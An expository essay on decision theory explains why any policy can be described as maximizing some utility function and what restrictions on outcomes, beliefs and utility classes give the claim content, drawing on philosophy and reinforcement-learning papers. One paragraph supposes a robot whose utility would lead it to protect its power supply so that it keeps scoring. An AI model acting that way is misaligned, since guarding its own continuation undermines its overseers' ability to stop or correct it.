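# Why any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function, and what gives the claim content

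## Utility functions, policies and what it means to represent behavior

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, maximizes a utility function when it always picks an option whose outcome has the highest number, or the highest average number when chance affects the outcome. Economists describe consumers this way, many philosophers treat it as a standard of rational choice, and some researchers use it to describe artificial intelligence. For any fixed pattern of behavior, one can write down some utility function that the behavior maximizes, so how informative the description is depends on which utility functions are allowed.

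### Outcomes, histories and policies

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a person planning a long walk decides whether to bring an umbrella. The walker would rather not carry it on a dry day, but would rather carry it than get wet. Rain is outside the walker's control. The act and the weather together settle the outcome, and each outcome has a utility:

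| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A walker with these utilities and probabilities who maximizes expected utility takes the umbrella.

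"Outcome" here means the walker's condition at the end of the walk, but in general an outcome is whatever the utility function takes as its argument. It could be a later state of the world, a short list of measured properties, or everything that happened along the way. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses "final outcome" for a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, assigns utility to a trajectory, which is the complete sequence of observations, actions and hidden states of the world.

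Suppose the walker now goes out every morning, sees either a grey or a clear sky, and then takes the umbrella or leaves it. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given time. For example, the history on the second morning might be "grey sky, took the umbrella, clear sky". A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history. "Take the umbrella whenever the sky is grey" is a policy, and so is "take it every other day, regardless of the sky". Policies may also be random, as Levine's definition allows. A policy must cover even histories it would never produce, so the grey-sky policy also specifies what the walker does the morning after leaving the umbrella behind under a grey sky. There are two possible histories when the walker chooses on the first morning and eight on the second, so a non-random policy for just two mornings settles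 ten choices, and there are 1,024 such policies.

### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists usually start from preferences and derive utilities from them. A preference relation specifies, for each pair of options, whether the agent finds one at least as good as the other. If the agent finds each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent between them. A utility function represents the relation if it assigns one option at least as high a number as another exactly when the agent finds the first at least as good as the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the simplest result, that for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the agent can compare every pair and its preferences are transitive. Transitivity means that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least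 as good as C.

Such a function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters. Order alone isn't enough to determine the best choice when outcomes are uncertain. If we replace the walker's 0, 5 and 10 with 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should now leave it instead of taking it.

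So the gaps between the numbers matter too, and measuring them requires gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Suppose the walker must choose between being dry but encumbered for certain and a lottery that gives "dry and free" with probability p and "wet" otherwise. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, the walker is indifferent at p = 1/2, because the middle outcome is halfway between the other two. With 2, 4 and 8, the walker is indifferent at p = 1/3. Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery of this sort with p = 0.4, so a walker with the first set of utilities takes the umbrella and a walker with the second leaves it.

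### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This doesn't explain why anyone's preferences over lotteries should follow expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered that question in the 1940s with a theorem that starts from such preferences and assumes they meet four conditions, or axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked in order of preference, such as wet, encumbered and free, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to the agent as the middle one. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, even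 if the coin is biased. Suppose the walker prefers the sure thing to the gamble and then learns that a coin toss may cancel the walk. Cancellation would be equally likely and equally annoying either way, so it gives the walker no reason to switch.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

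EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ L(o) · u(o),

L(o) being the probability that L gives to outcome o.

The proof builds the function. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order. Give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, every outcome in between has a matching gamble on the best against the worst, and the winning probability in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then lets one swap each prize in a lottery for its matching gamble without changing how much the agent likes the lottery. After all the swaps, any lottery has turned into a single gamble between best and worst, and its chance of the best is the original lottery's expected utility. Between two gambles of that form the agent prefers the better chance. (The argument also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same overall odds.)

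The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary, because the theorem fixes u only up to scale and zero point. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Multiplying the walker's original utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 21 and 41. Taking the umbrella now scores 21 and leaving it scores 17, so the walker still takes it. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in unit and zero point but agree on which of two temperature gaps is larger. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, denies that the zero point reflects any "real" fact about the agent's utilities. For the same reason, a walker with a utility of 10 for a free, dry walk is not necessarily happier than a neighbor with a utility of 3.

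Once the outcomes are fixed, the axioms rule out many patterns of choice. In the early 1950s Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices between money lotteries in which many people violate independence, without seeming irrational to themselves or to others. Continuity is also disputed. Many people would say that no chance of winning $10 could make up for even a tiny chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of being killed.

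### Representing, computing and wanting

If a neighbor watches the walker for a year and finds a utility function that fits every choice, the neighbor has shown that a utility function can represent the walker's choices. People often infer more than this shows, concluding that the walker computes such a function and wants what it ranks highly.

A utility function that represents someone's choices doesn't show how they made them. The walker may take the umbrella on grey mornings out of a childhood habit, and may never have heard of probability. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, expected utility theory assesses the results of decision procedures without proposing one, and rational agents act as if they maximize expected utility but need not have the concept. An agent can also calculate expected utilities and fail to maximize them. For example, a program could store a utility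 for every outcome and calculate expected utilities before each choice, but make so many rounding errors that its choices fit a quite different function or, if the outcomes are held fixed, no function at all.

Wanting is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what utility is. Buchak separates two disputes. One is whether preferences define an agent's utilities or only give evidence of them. The other is whether utility corresponds to something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, or is just a convenient summary of preferences. If utility is just a summary, the neighbor's function adds nothing to the list of preferences it was built from. If utility is psychologically real, the function might describe what the neighbor desires, but it could also fit the neighbor's choices and still get those desires wrong.

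The missing premise is that anyone who can be represented as having certain beliefs and utilities really has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Reality Condition. Several philosophers reject it because the same agent can also be represented in other kinds of ways. In the umbrella example, we could say that the walker has a degree of belief of 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain, which violates the laws of probability because the two don't add up to 1. We could add that the walker takes the square root of each belief before multiplying it by a utility. The square roots are 0.6 and 0.4, so every choice is the same as before. Since the choices fit both descriptions equally well, defenders of the standard one have to appeal to something else, such as its usefulness in explanation or independent facts about what the walker believes.

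Even with orthodox probabilities, behavior may not determine what someone wants. The walker who takes the umbrella might think rain 60 percent likely and assign getting wet a utility of 0, or think rain only 20 percent likely and assign getting wet a utility of −20. Leaving the umbrella scores 4 in both cases, since 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 = 4. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, an AI agent's behavior fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences can fix both probabilities and utilities, but he needed his own axioms and preferences over a vast range of acts. Some of those acts are impossible to perform, such as one that ends in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

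How strong the axioms are also depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, as in the "revealed preference" tradition in economics, completeness holds automatically, since the agent always chooses something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, in which case completeness can fail when a person has no settled judgment between two very different goods.

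### The money pump

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't establish that anyone should obey its axioms. The best-known argument for obeying them concerns transitivity. Suppose a trader prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. Starting with an apple, the trader pays a cent to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. The trader then has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and the same trades can be repeated.

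Decision theorists call such a trader a money pump. No utility function on fruit represents its preferences, because the banana would need a higher number than the apple, the cherry higher than the banana, and the apple higher than the cherry, and therefore higher than itself. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the original example, which involves academic jobs, in 1955. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean holds three contracts, and a candidate with cyclic preferences slips him $20 for each exchange until the candidate has the first contract again and $60 less.

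The trader's three swaps are a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better by the agent's own preferences. The trader could have kept the apple and ended up with the same fruit and three more cents. But neither of the walker's acts dominates the other, since taking the umbrella is better in rain and leaving it is better in sunshine. Carrying a heavy umbrella full of holes would be dominated, because the walker does better without it in any weather.

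The words "by the agent's own preferences" are needed because, as Gustafsson notes, it is not irrational to give money away if one does not prefer having more of it. An observer who sees only the three trades could suppose that the trader likes getting rid of cents, in which case there was no loss. The argument also assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get the thing they prefer.

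The money-pump argument also assumes a short-sighted trader. Suppose the trader knows all three offers in advance, and that refusing one ends the trading. It can see that once it holds the cherry it will pay to get the apple back, so accepting the second offer means ending up with an apple. It prefers the banana, so it stops after the first trade, having paid one cent for a fruit it likes better. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump but argues that more elaborate sequences of offers catch foresighted agents as well. Either way, the Effective Altruism Forum post *there are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, which might be false, while the theorem can be proved without them. The same caution applies when Levine and others extend the reasoning to AI systems, suggesting that competition may weed out agents that can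 be exploited.

Suppose we claim that the walker maximizes expected utility, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for the three outcomes. The walker should then leave the umbrella at home whenever the chance of rain is below one half, and carrying it on even one dry-looking morning would count against the claim. No such prediction follows if we claim only that the walker maximizes some utility function over outcomes of some kind. Even the fruit trader may fit that description if the function can range over whole histories of trades instead of fruit and cents.

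## How to build a utility function for any policy

The fruit trader loses a cent on every swap, yet some utility function over whole histories makes those swaps the best choices available. The construction works for any policy π that picks a single action after every history. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise,

and add up these scores over all the steps of a history. For the trader, accepting a swap scores 1 and refusing scores 0. Accepting all three scores 3, and refusing any of them scores at most 2. The lost cents have no effect on the total, because U doesn't depend on them.

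### A robot that only twitches

A hypothetical robot has a timer that makes its motors twitch once a second. It could also stay still or roll toward the door, but it never does either. It has a camera, but the camera's input doesn't affect the motors. Its policy is "twitch after every history", so the utility function U assigns 1 to a twitch and 0 to any other action.

Suppose the robot runs for T seconds. A policy can score at most 1 each second, so its total can be at most T. Twitching every second totals exactly T, so the robot's policy maximizes U. This is true whatever the camera shows, so the policy also maximizes expected utility, whatever the probabilities are. Any policy with some chance of doing something other than twitching has an expected total below T. The policies that tie with the robot's differ from it only after histories that never occur, such as those in which the robot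 has already stood still.

The proof for twitching also works for any of the walker's 1,024 policies for two mornings. Each policy has its own U, a table with one row for each of the ten histories and a 1 in each row beside the action the policy prescribes.

The robot computes none of this. A program that chose its actions by maximizing U would have to work out what π does before it could score its options. It would then already know which action to take, so the scoring would be unnecessary.

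### Runs that can end early

The proof depends on the run lasting T seconds whatever the robot does. Suppose instead that the robot's power cable is loose and the first twitch pulls it out. The robot scores 1 and stops. If it had stayed still for the first second, a technician would have tightened the cable, and the robot could have twitched twice before the run ended, for a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. "Always twitch" no longer maximizes U, because staying still for the first second gives the robot more time to score. An agent that maximized this U would protect its power supply so that it could twitch more later, which the robot on a timer does not do.

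The repair is to give 1 for a step only if every action so far, including the latest, agrees with π. To see that this works, compare π with any other policy σ. Until σ first departs from π, the two take the same actions, face the same observations with the same probabilities and earn the same score. At the departure σ gets 0, and it gets 0 at every later step too. π gets 1 at that step and never less than 0 afterwards. So π has the higher expected total whenever σ has any chance of departing from it. (If a run can go on forever, the total may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks each step's score relative to the one before and keeps the sum finite.)

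Another repair is to give 0 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for each action that doesn't. Following the policy throughout then totals 0, the highest possible total for a run of any length.

| Scoring rule | Twitch once, then stop | Stay still once, then twitch twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each obedient step | 1 | 2 |
| 1 for each step with no disobedience so far | 1 | 0 |
| −1 for each disobedient step | 0 | −1 |

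The bottom rule is the top rule with 1 subtracted at every step. Subtracting the same constant from the utility of every run would preserve their order, but these runs have different lengths. The short run loses 1 and the long run loses 3, which reverses their order.

Daniel Dewey used the whole-history rule in an early draft of *Learning what to value* (2011). He defined a kind of utility-maximizing agent, the O-maximizer, and concluded that O-maximizers share no characteristic behavior, because any agent can be written as one. Its utility is 1 if every action in the history is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

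The same idea can be useful to an engineer. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used it to examine whether a reward function, which gives a learning program a number at each step, can express whatever a user intends. Let H be the set of histories in which the program behaves as intended. They argue that if H is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all stay within H. One example rewards the program every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. For the robot, H would contain the histories in which it has only ever twitched. The paper adds that a reward model might lack the capacity to represent such a function, or might need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it.

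The −1 rule comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In their version, the policy depends only on the current state of the world, and the reward depends only on that state and the action taken in it. They prove that in every environment, every such policy is optimal under some reward function of this narrower kind.

### Constant utility and invented beliefs

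A still simpler function gives every outcome the same number. All policies, including the robot's, then tie for best. The same observation appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. According to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kalman posed an early form of this inference problem for control systems in 1964, and Ng and Russell brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Ng and Russell with first noticing that a reward of zero everywhere could explain any observed behavior. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the all-zero reward as an example of why the problem has no unique answer.

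More data of the same kind doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant, because any behavior is optimal under a constant reward. The same reasoning applies to any number of experiments, although several together can narrow down the possible non-constant rewards.

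Banning constant functions, or requiring the observed policy to score strictly higher than the alternatives, does not rule out indicator functions, which equal 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The robot's indicator function equals 1 when it twitches and 0 when it does anything else, so it is not constant and it ranks twitching strictly above any other behavior.

An ordinary utility function can also fit the behavior if the beliefs are strange enough. Suppose we say that the robot cares only about the building it is in, assigning a utility of 1 if it stands and 0 if it burns down, and believes that doing anything other than twitching would certainly start a fire. Twitching then has an expected utility of 1, and every alternative has 0. The robot never stops twitching, so it never gets evidence against the belief.

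This works for any policy π and any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another, because we can suppose that the agent expects the best outcome if it follows π and the worst if it departs from it. Restricting the utility functions therefore doesn't give the claim content unless we also restrict the beliefs. For example, carrying the umbrella every morning for a year fits the walker's original utilities if the walker always thinks rain is at least 50 percent likely. To object, we would need evidence about what the walker believes, or a rule that beliefs must be somehow related to the weather records.

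### Policies that toss a coin

So far π has picked one action after every history. Suppose instead that an agent at a fork in the road goes left 70 percent of the time, at random. Let L and R be the expected utilities of going left and going right. Going left with probability p has an expected utility of

pL + (1 − p)R = R + p(L − R),

which is a straight line in p. If L is greater than R, the best choice is to go left every time, and if R is greater, the best choice is never to go left. A 70/30 split is optimal only if L = R, in which case 60/40 is also optimal, as is every other split. Some utility functions do put 70/30 above 60/40, but all of them put "always left" above both.

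The −1 rule assigns 0 to both left and right here, because the agent sometimes does each, and −1 to anything else, such as turning back. Skalse and colleagues point out that under this rule, a random policy ties for best with every policy that avoids the actions the random policy never takes, while a non-random policy is the only optimum.

Letting utility depend on the whole history doesn't help. Suppose the agent meets ten forks and we give a utility of 1 to histories with exactly seven left turns. The coin-tosser gets seven only about 27 percent of the time, but a policy of turning left seven times and then right three times gets it every time. In general, following a random policy is equivalent to drawing one non-random policy from a collection and following that. The random policy's expected utility is the average over the collection, so at least one member does at least as well.

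The coin-tosser still maximizes some utility function, because ties count as maximizing. A stronger claim, that the agent's policy is better than every policy that would behave differently, is false for any agent that truly randomizes. It can hold for a robot that gets its "random" numbers from a program with a fixed starting value, since that robot's behavior is fully determined and therefore has an indicator function.

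This limit applies only to agents that maximize expected utility. Many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choice is. For the fork, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero for an agent that always goes left and largest for a 50/50 split. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a lemma that covers this case. A reward built from the logarithm of the probability with which a policy takes each action makes that policy optimal.

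In the fork example, going left gets a reward of ln 0.7, or about −0.36, and going right gets ln 0.3, or about −1.20. Expected reward plus entropy is exactly 0 for the 70/30 split, about −0.02 for 60/40 and about −0.36 for always going left. The 70/30 split is now the only optimal policy. Under this objective, the triviality returns in a stronger form, because every policy that gives each action some chance is uniquely optimal for some reward.

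### What counterfactual choices add

These constructions are consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that only preferences satisfying four axioms have an expected utility function, because a policy contains much less information than the preferences the theorem starts from. In a world without chance, each policy produces one complete history. Watching the robot tells us only that this history happened when others could have. We can always rank it first and tie all the others below it, and such a ranking is transitive. Continuity and independence restrict only preferences between lotteries, so they don't apply here.

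The theorem starts from preferences between every pair of lotteries, including those the agent never faces. If we knew these counterfactual choices as well, the claim that the agent maximizes expected utility would no longer be vacuous. Suppose we could offer the fruit trader complete histories, two at a time, and start each time with a fresh copy of the trader. If it picks the second over the first, the third over the second and the first over the third, no assignment of numbers to those histories fits all its choices. (A determined defender could say that the act of picking is part of what the trader gets, so that the same history offered twice is really two outcomes.)

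A small example from Skalse and colleagues shows how much a full set of comparisons can rule out. An agent starts in one of two rooms, each equally likely, and at every step decides which room to be in next. Rewards depend on the current room and the choice, and each step counts half as much as the one before. If the agent only looks at which room it is in, it has four non-random policies: always go to room 0, always go to room 1, stay put, or keep switching. Any of the four can be the best under some reward. But of the 24 ways to rank all four without ties, only half come from any reward at all. (They count six out of 12, having fixed the order of one pair, and reversing the sign of every reward gives the other six.)

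A short calculation shows why. Write a for the reward for staying in room 0, d for staying in room 1, b for moving from room 1 to room 0, and c for moving from room 0 to room 1. Doubled to avoid fractions, the expected totals are:

| Policy | Twice the expected total |
|---|---|
| Always go to room 0 | 3a + b |
| Always go to room 1 | 3d + c |
| Stay put | 2a + 2d |
| Keep switching | 2b + 2c |

Whatever the rewards are, the average of the top two rows equals three quarters of "stay put" plus one quarter of "keep switching", so "stay put" and "keep switching" can't both beat the other two policies. An agent that ranked them that way can't be maximizing a reward of this kind, though you couldn't tell this from its favorite policy alone.

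The same agent's behavior under different conditions is another source of counterfactual evidence. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a simulation with ten states and five actions. A program that fully knew one optimal policy and how actions change the state found a reward that produced nearly the same policy but did not match the true reward. The paper also proves that, for agents with an entropy bonus, behavior under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant. Behavior in another environment could then contradict that reward. The result assumes that the same reward applies in every environment. If each environment can have its own reward, we can again find rewards that fit any policy.

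### The admissible class

It is a theorem that every policy maximizes some utility function, so saying that an agent maximizes some utility function excludes no policy. Let the admissible class C be the set of utility functions allowed when rationalizing behavior. The claim that an agent maximizes a utility function in C excludes every policy that maximizes no member of C, which may be nearly all policies, depending on C.

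In the two-morning walk, the class of allowed utility functions determines how many policies can be optimal. Suppose the umbrella doesn't affect the weather, the two mornings' utilities add up, and the walker must have a strictly best choice after every history. If utility may depend only on the sky and on whether the walker takes the umbrella, the walker has one best choice for grey mornings and one for clear mornings, so only four of the 1,024 policies qualify. If utility may also depend on which morning it is, 16 qualify. If it may depend on the whole history, all 1,024 do.

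Adding utility functions to a class never makes it exclude more policies, but a small class isn't always informative. If ties are allowed, every policy maximizes a constant function, so a class containing only that function excludes nothing. In the walk example, allowing ties and constant functions makes all 1,024 policies optimal again, even when utility depends only on the sky and the umbrella.

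Any one indicator function rules out a lot of behavior. The robot's function is incompatible with a single second of stillness. But nobody can write that function down without already knowing the policy. An observer who has seen the robot twitch 100 times could write a function that gives 1 for twitching forever, or one that gives 1 for twitching 100 times and then keeping still. Both fit everything observed so far, but they imply different behavior in the next second. If the observer has to choose a class of functions before watching, and the class is narrow enough, the first 100 seconds may settle what the robot should do in the next one. Some proposals narrow the class by favoring simple functions, which would count against a function that just copies the policy.

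Dividing outcomes more finely also widens the class, which can save the claim. A walker who takes an umbrella every other day, whatever the sky, maximizes no function that gives a strictly best choice for each kind of sky. The same walker does maximize a function if carrying the umbrella on Monday and carrying it on Tuesday count as different outcomes.

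## When two outcomes count as the same

Finer outcomes can also remove the fruit trader's cycle, in which a banana beats an apple, a cherry beats a banana and an apple beats a cherry. Suppose that "an apple when a banana was on offer" and "an apple when a cherry was on offer" are different outcomes. These utilities then fit all three choices:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Apple when a cherry was on offer | 4 |
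| Cherry | 3 |
| Banana | 2 |
| Apple when a banana was on offer | 1 |

The trader now always takes the outcome with the higher number. The cycle is gone because the apple can have more than one place in the ranking.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that the same trick works on any three options in a cycle. It also extends to any pattern of choices between pairs. If we label each of the three fruits with the fruit it was offered against, we get six outcomes. Each occurs in only one choice, so we can assign utility 1 to the fruit the trader takes and 0 to the fruit it leaves. This is the same indicator function as before, with menus in place of histories. An observer who may relabel outcomes this freely will never find a violation of transitivity.

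### Maurice and Herb

The question of when two outcomes count as the same is what philosophers call the problem of individuation. Some fine distinctions between outcomes seem right, so banning them all would be a poor solution. In John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), a man called Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly, whereas turning them down for Rome would only show that he is cultured. His preferences form a cycle, yet he has a sensible reason for each. If we split "home" into two outcomes, he ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home as a coward.

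Filipović's investor, Herb, has similarly cyclic preferences. He cares only about returns, and he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Treating these as two different outcomes makes his ranking transitive too. Maurice seems reasonable and Herb seems muddled, but the same formal repair works for both, so anyone who wants to allow it for Maurice and not for Herb needs a further rule.

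### Choices that depend on the menu

Maurice's preferences depend on the menu, the set of options on offer. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used cases like this to argue that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

In one of Sen's examples, a guest offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one. Offered only the small and medium slices, the guest takes the small one. These choices break a condition Sen calls property α, which requires an agent that picks something from a larger menu to also pick it from any smaller menu that still includes it. Anyone who ranks the slices and takes the best one available meets this condition, since a slice that beats two rivals also beats either of them alone. But the guest is being polite and leaves the largest slice for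 someone else. If the guest only wanted as much cake as possible, both choices would be mistakes.

In another example, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays home after learning that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine. The extra option changes the choice because the person learns something about the host from it.

One objection to Sen is that the formal conditions work well enough once the agent's aim is specified. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, describe two such repairs. In the first, Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura let a norm forbid certain options on each menu and require the agent to choose among the rest, and most of the standard theory still holds. In the second, Bossert treats "going to tea" in the tea case as an option with an uncertain outcome. The person likes tea in a house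 without cocaine best, then staying at home, then tea in a house with cocaine, and having cocaine least. This ranking explains both why they accept the first invitation, when the house probably has no cocaine, and why they prefer to stay at home once the offer of cocaine shows that it does.

Sen could accept both repairs, since each starts from a norm or a belief that, as he argued, the choices alone do not reveal. But the repairs show that formal conditions are still of some use once the aims are known.

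### The Allais choices

The most famous dispute about when two outcomes count as the same concerns Maurice Allais's money lotteries. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais was arguing about "the rational man" rather than predicting what real people do. If so, pointing out that people make mistakes does not answer him.

Baccelli and Mongin restate his lotteries with an urn of 100 numbered balls, from which someone draws one. The prizes are in millions of French francs:

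| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses between A and B, and then between C and D. Allais thought it reasonable to take A, which guarantees a fortune, and D, because C and D will both probably pay nothing and D's prize is far larger. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so let u(0) = 0. Then

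EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.11·u(100) − 0.10·u(500)

EU(C) − EU(D) = 0.11·u(100) − 0.10·u(500).

The two differences are equal, but preferring A requires a positive difference and preferring D requires a negative one, so no utility function on sums of money fits both choices. The pairs differ only in the prize on balls 12 to 100, which is 100 for both A and B and 0 for both C and D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom, a prize common to both options should not affect the choice between them.

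Now suppose that drawing ball 11 after choosing B leads to a different outcome from plain nothing, namely "nothing, after giving up a certain 100 million". Call its utility r. Let u(100) = 10, u(500) = 12 and r = −20. The expected utilities are:

| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.10 × 12 + 0.01 × (−20) + 0.89 × 10 | 9.9 |
| C | 0.11 × 10 | 1.1 |
| D | 0.10 × 12 | 1.2 |

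A beats B and D beats C, so the violation is gone. With these values for the prizes, any r below −10 gives this result. The regret has to lower the agent's utility by more than winning 100 million francs would raise it. That is a lot, but perhaps not absurd for someone who has just given up a fortune.

### What redescription costs

We inferred the value of r only from the choices it was meant to explain. If we are free to pick it, the opposite pattern, B and C, also maximizes expected utility for an agent who enjoys losing in this way (for example, with u(100) = 10, u(500) = 10.5 and r = 6). All four combinations of choices then fit the theory, so the experiment can't count against it. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that such flexibility meant zero was no longer the same as zero.

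Amos Tversky generalized the complaint in 1975. He wrote that, without constraints, one can always interpret the consequences so that the axioms hold, and the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin). The theory then can't be used to predict what people will choose or to show that they are choosing badly.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts the first half of this and thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists want laws of supply and demand, which require a utility function defined on material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how to promote any goals given one's information, so their utility function must cover everything the agent ultimately cares about, including safety, fairness and regret. For any behavior, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to display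 it, and Schwarz thinks the theory should allow for that agent. He also denies that sums of money are the default description of outcomes. Savage himself wanted descriptions that included everything relevant to the agent.

Tversky's complaint about norms remains. Schwarz's version can still criticize someone whose goals we know from another source, such as Herb, who told us he only wants returns, but not someone whose goals we infer from the behavior itself. Adrian Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, describes Sylvester, who decides that being a rich dentist would make him happier than being a poet, then finds himself writing poems and neglecting his practice, and regrets it even as he does it. An observer who revised their view of Sylvester's priorities to match his conduct would have to conclude that he is doing what he most wants, and that he could never do otherwise.

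### When it is rational to care

Under Broome's rule, two outcomes count as different exactly when some difference between them could give a rational agent a reason to prefer one. An apple is no better or worse because there was a cherry beside it, so the fruit trader's apple gets only one utility and the trader's preferences still form a cycle. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, Maurice may count it as a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is something else. Whether the Allais choices are consistent depends on whether it is rational to mind losing a certain fortune more than losing a long shot. If it is, winning nothing counts as a different outcome in each case, and the choices are consistent.

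The main objection to Broome's rule is that it brings a judgment of value into a theory of consistency. Many decision theorists agree with David Hume that a preference can be irrational only in combination with others. Broome's rule forbids some preferences on their own, because it requires any rational agent to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in the right way.

Broome accepts this and uses it against the Humeans. He argues that without some such judgment, transitivity rules out no pattern of practical preferences, so Humeans must either give up their principle or let people prefer anything in any pattern.

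Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends the Humeans by separating decision theory from the theory of how to represent decisions. Decision theory takes a description of the problem as given and assumes that it contains everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational under the description with three places but not under the one with two kinds of home, and he can't claim that both are complete. The separate theory has to determine which description is correct, because decision theory can't. Filipović is unconvinced, since a complete description of what Herb cares about would mention which shares were on offer together, and Herb would then count as rational. If the separate theory rules out that description, it has to make the kind of judgment that Humeans wanted to avoid.

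Broome's rule is also hard to apply. Filipović imagines another Maurice, who would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to count staying home as two different outcomes. To answer that, we need to know whether it is rational for Maurice to prefer one version to the other, which the rule was supposed to help us decide.

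Schwarz raises a different objection. An agent might irrationally prefer one outcome to another and pay to get it. Under Broome's rule the two outcomes have the same utility, so the agent seems to be wasting money and failing to maximize. Schwarz finds it more natural to say that the agent does maximize utility but has a foolish desire. In this case, Broome's rule gives the theory content by counting a fault in the agent's desires as a fault in how the agent acts on them.

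### Redescription and money pumps

A defender of transitivity cannot use the money pump to decide which outcomes to count as the same, because relabeling the apple does not save the trader any money. When the trader swaps its cherry for an apple, it holds the best outcome in its ranking. When someone then offers a banana, the apple it holds becomes the worst outcome, although no trade has taken place. The trader still pays to improve its position at every step, as it did before the relabeling.

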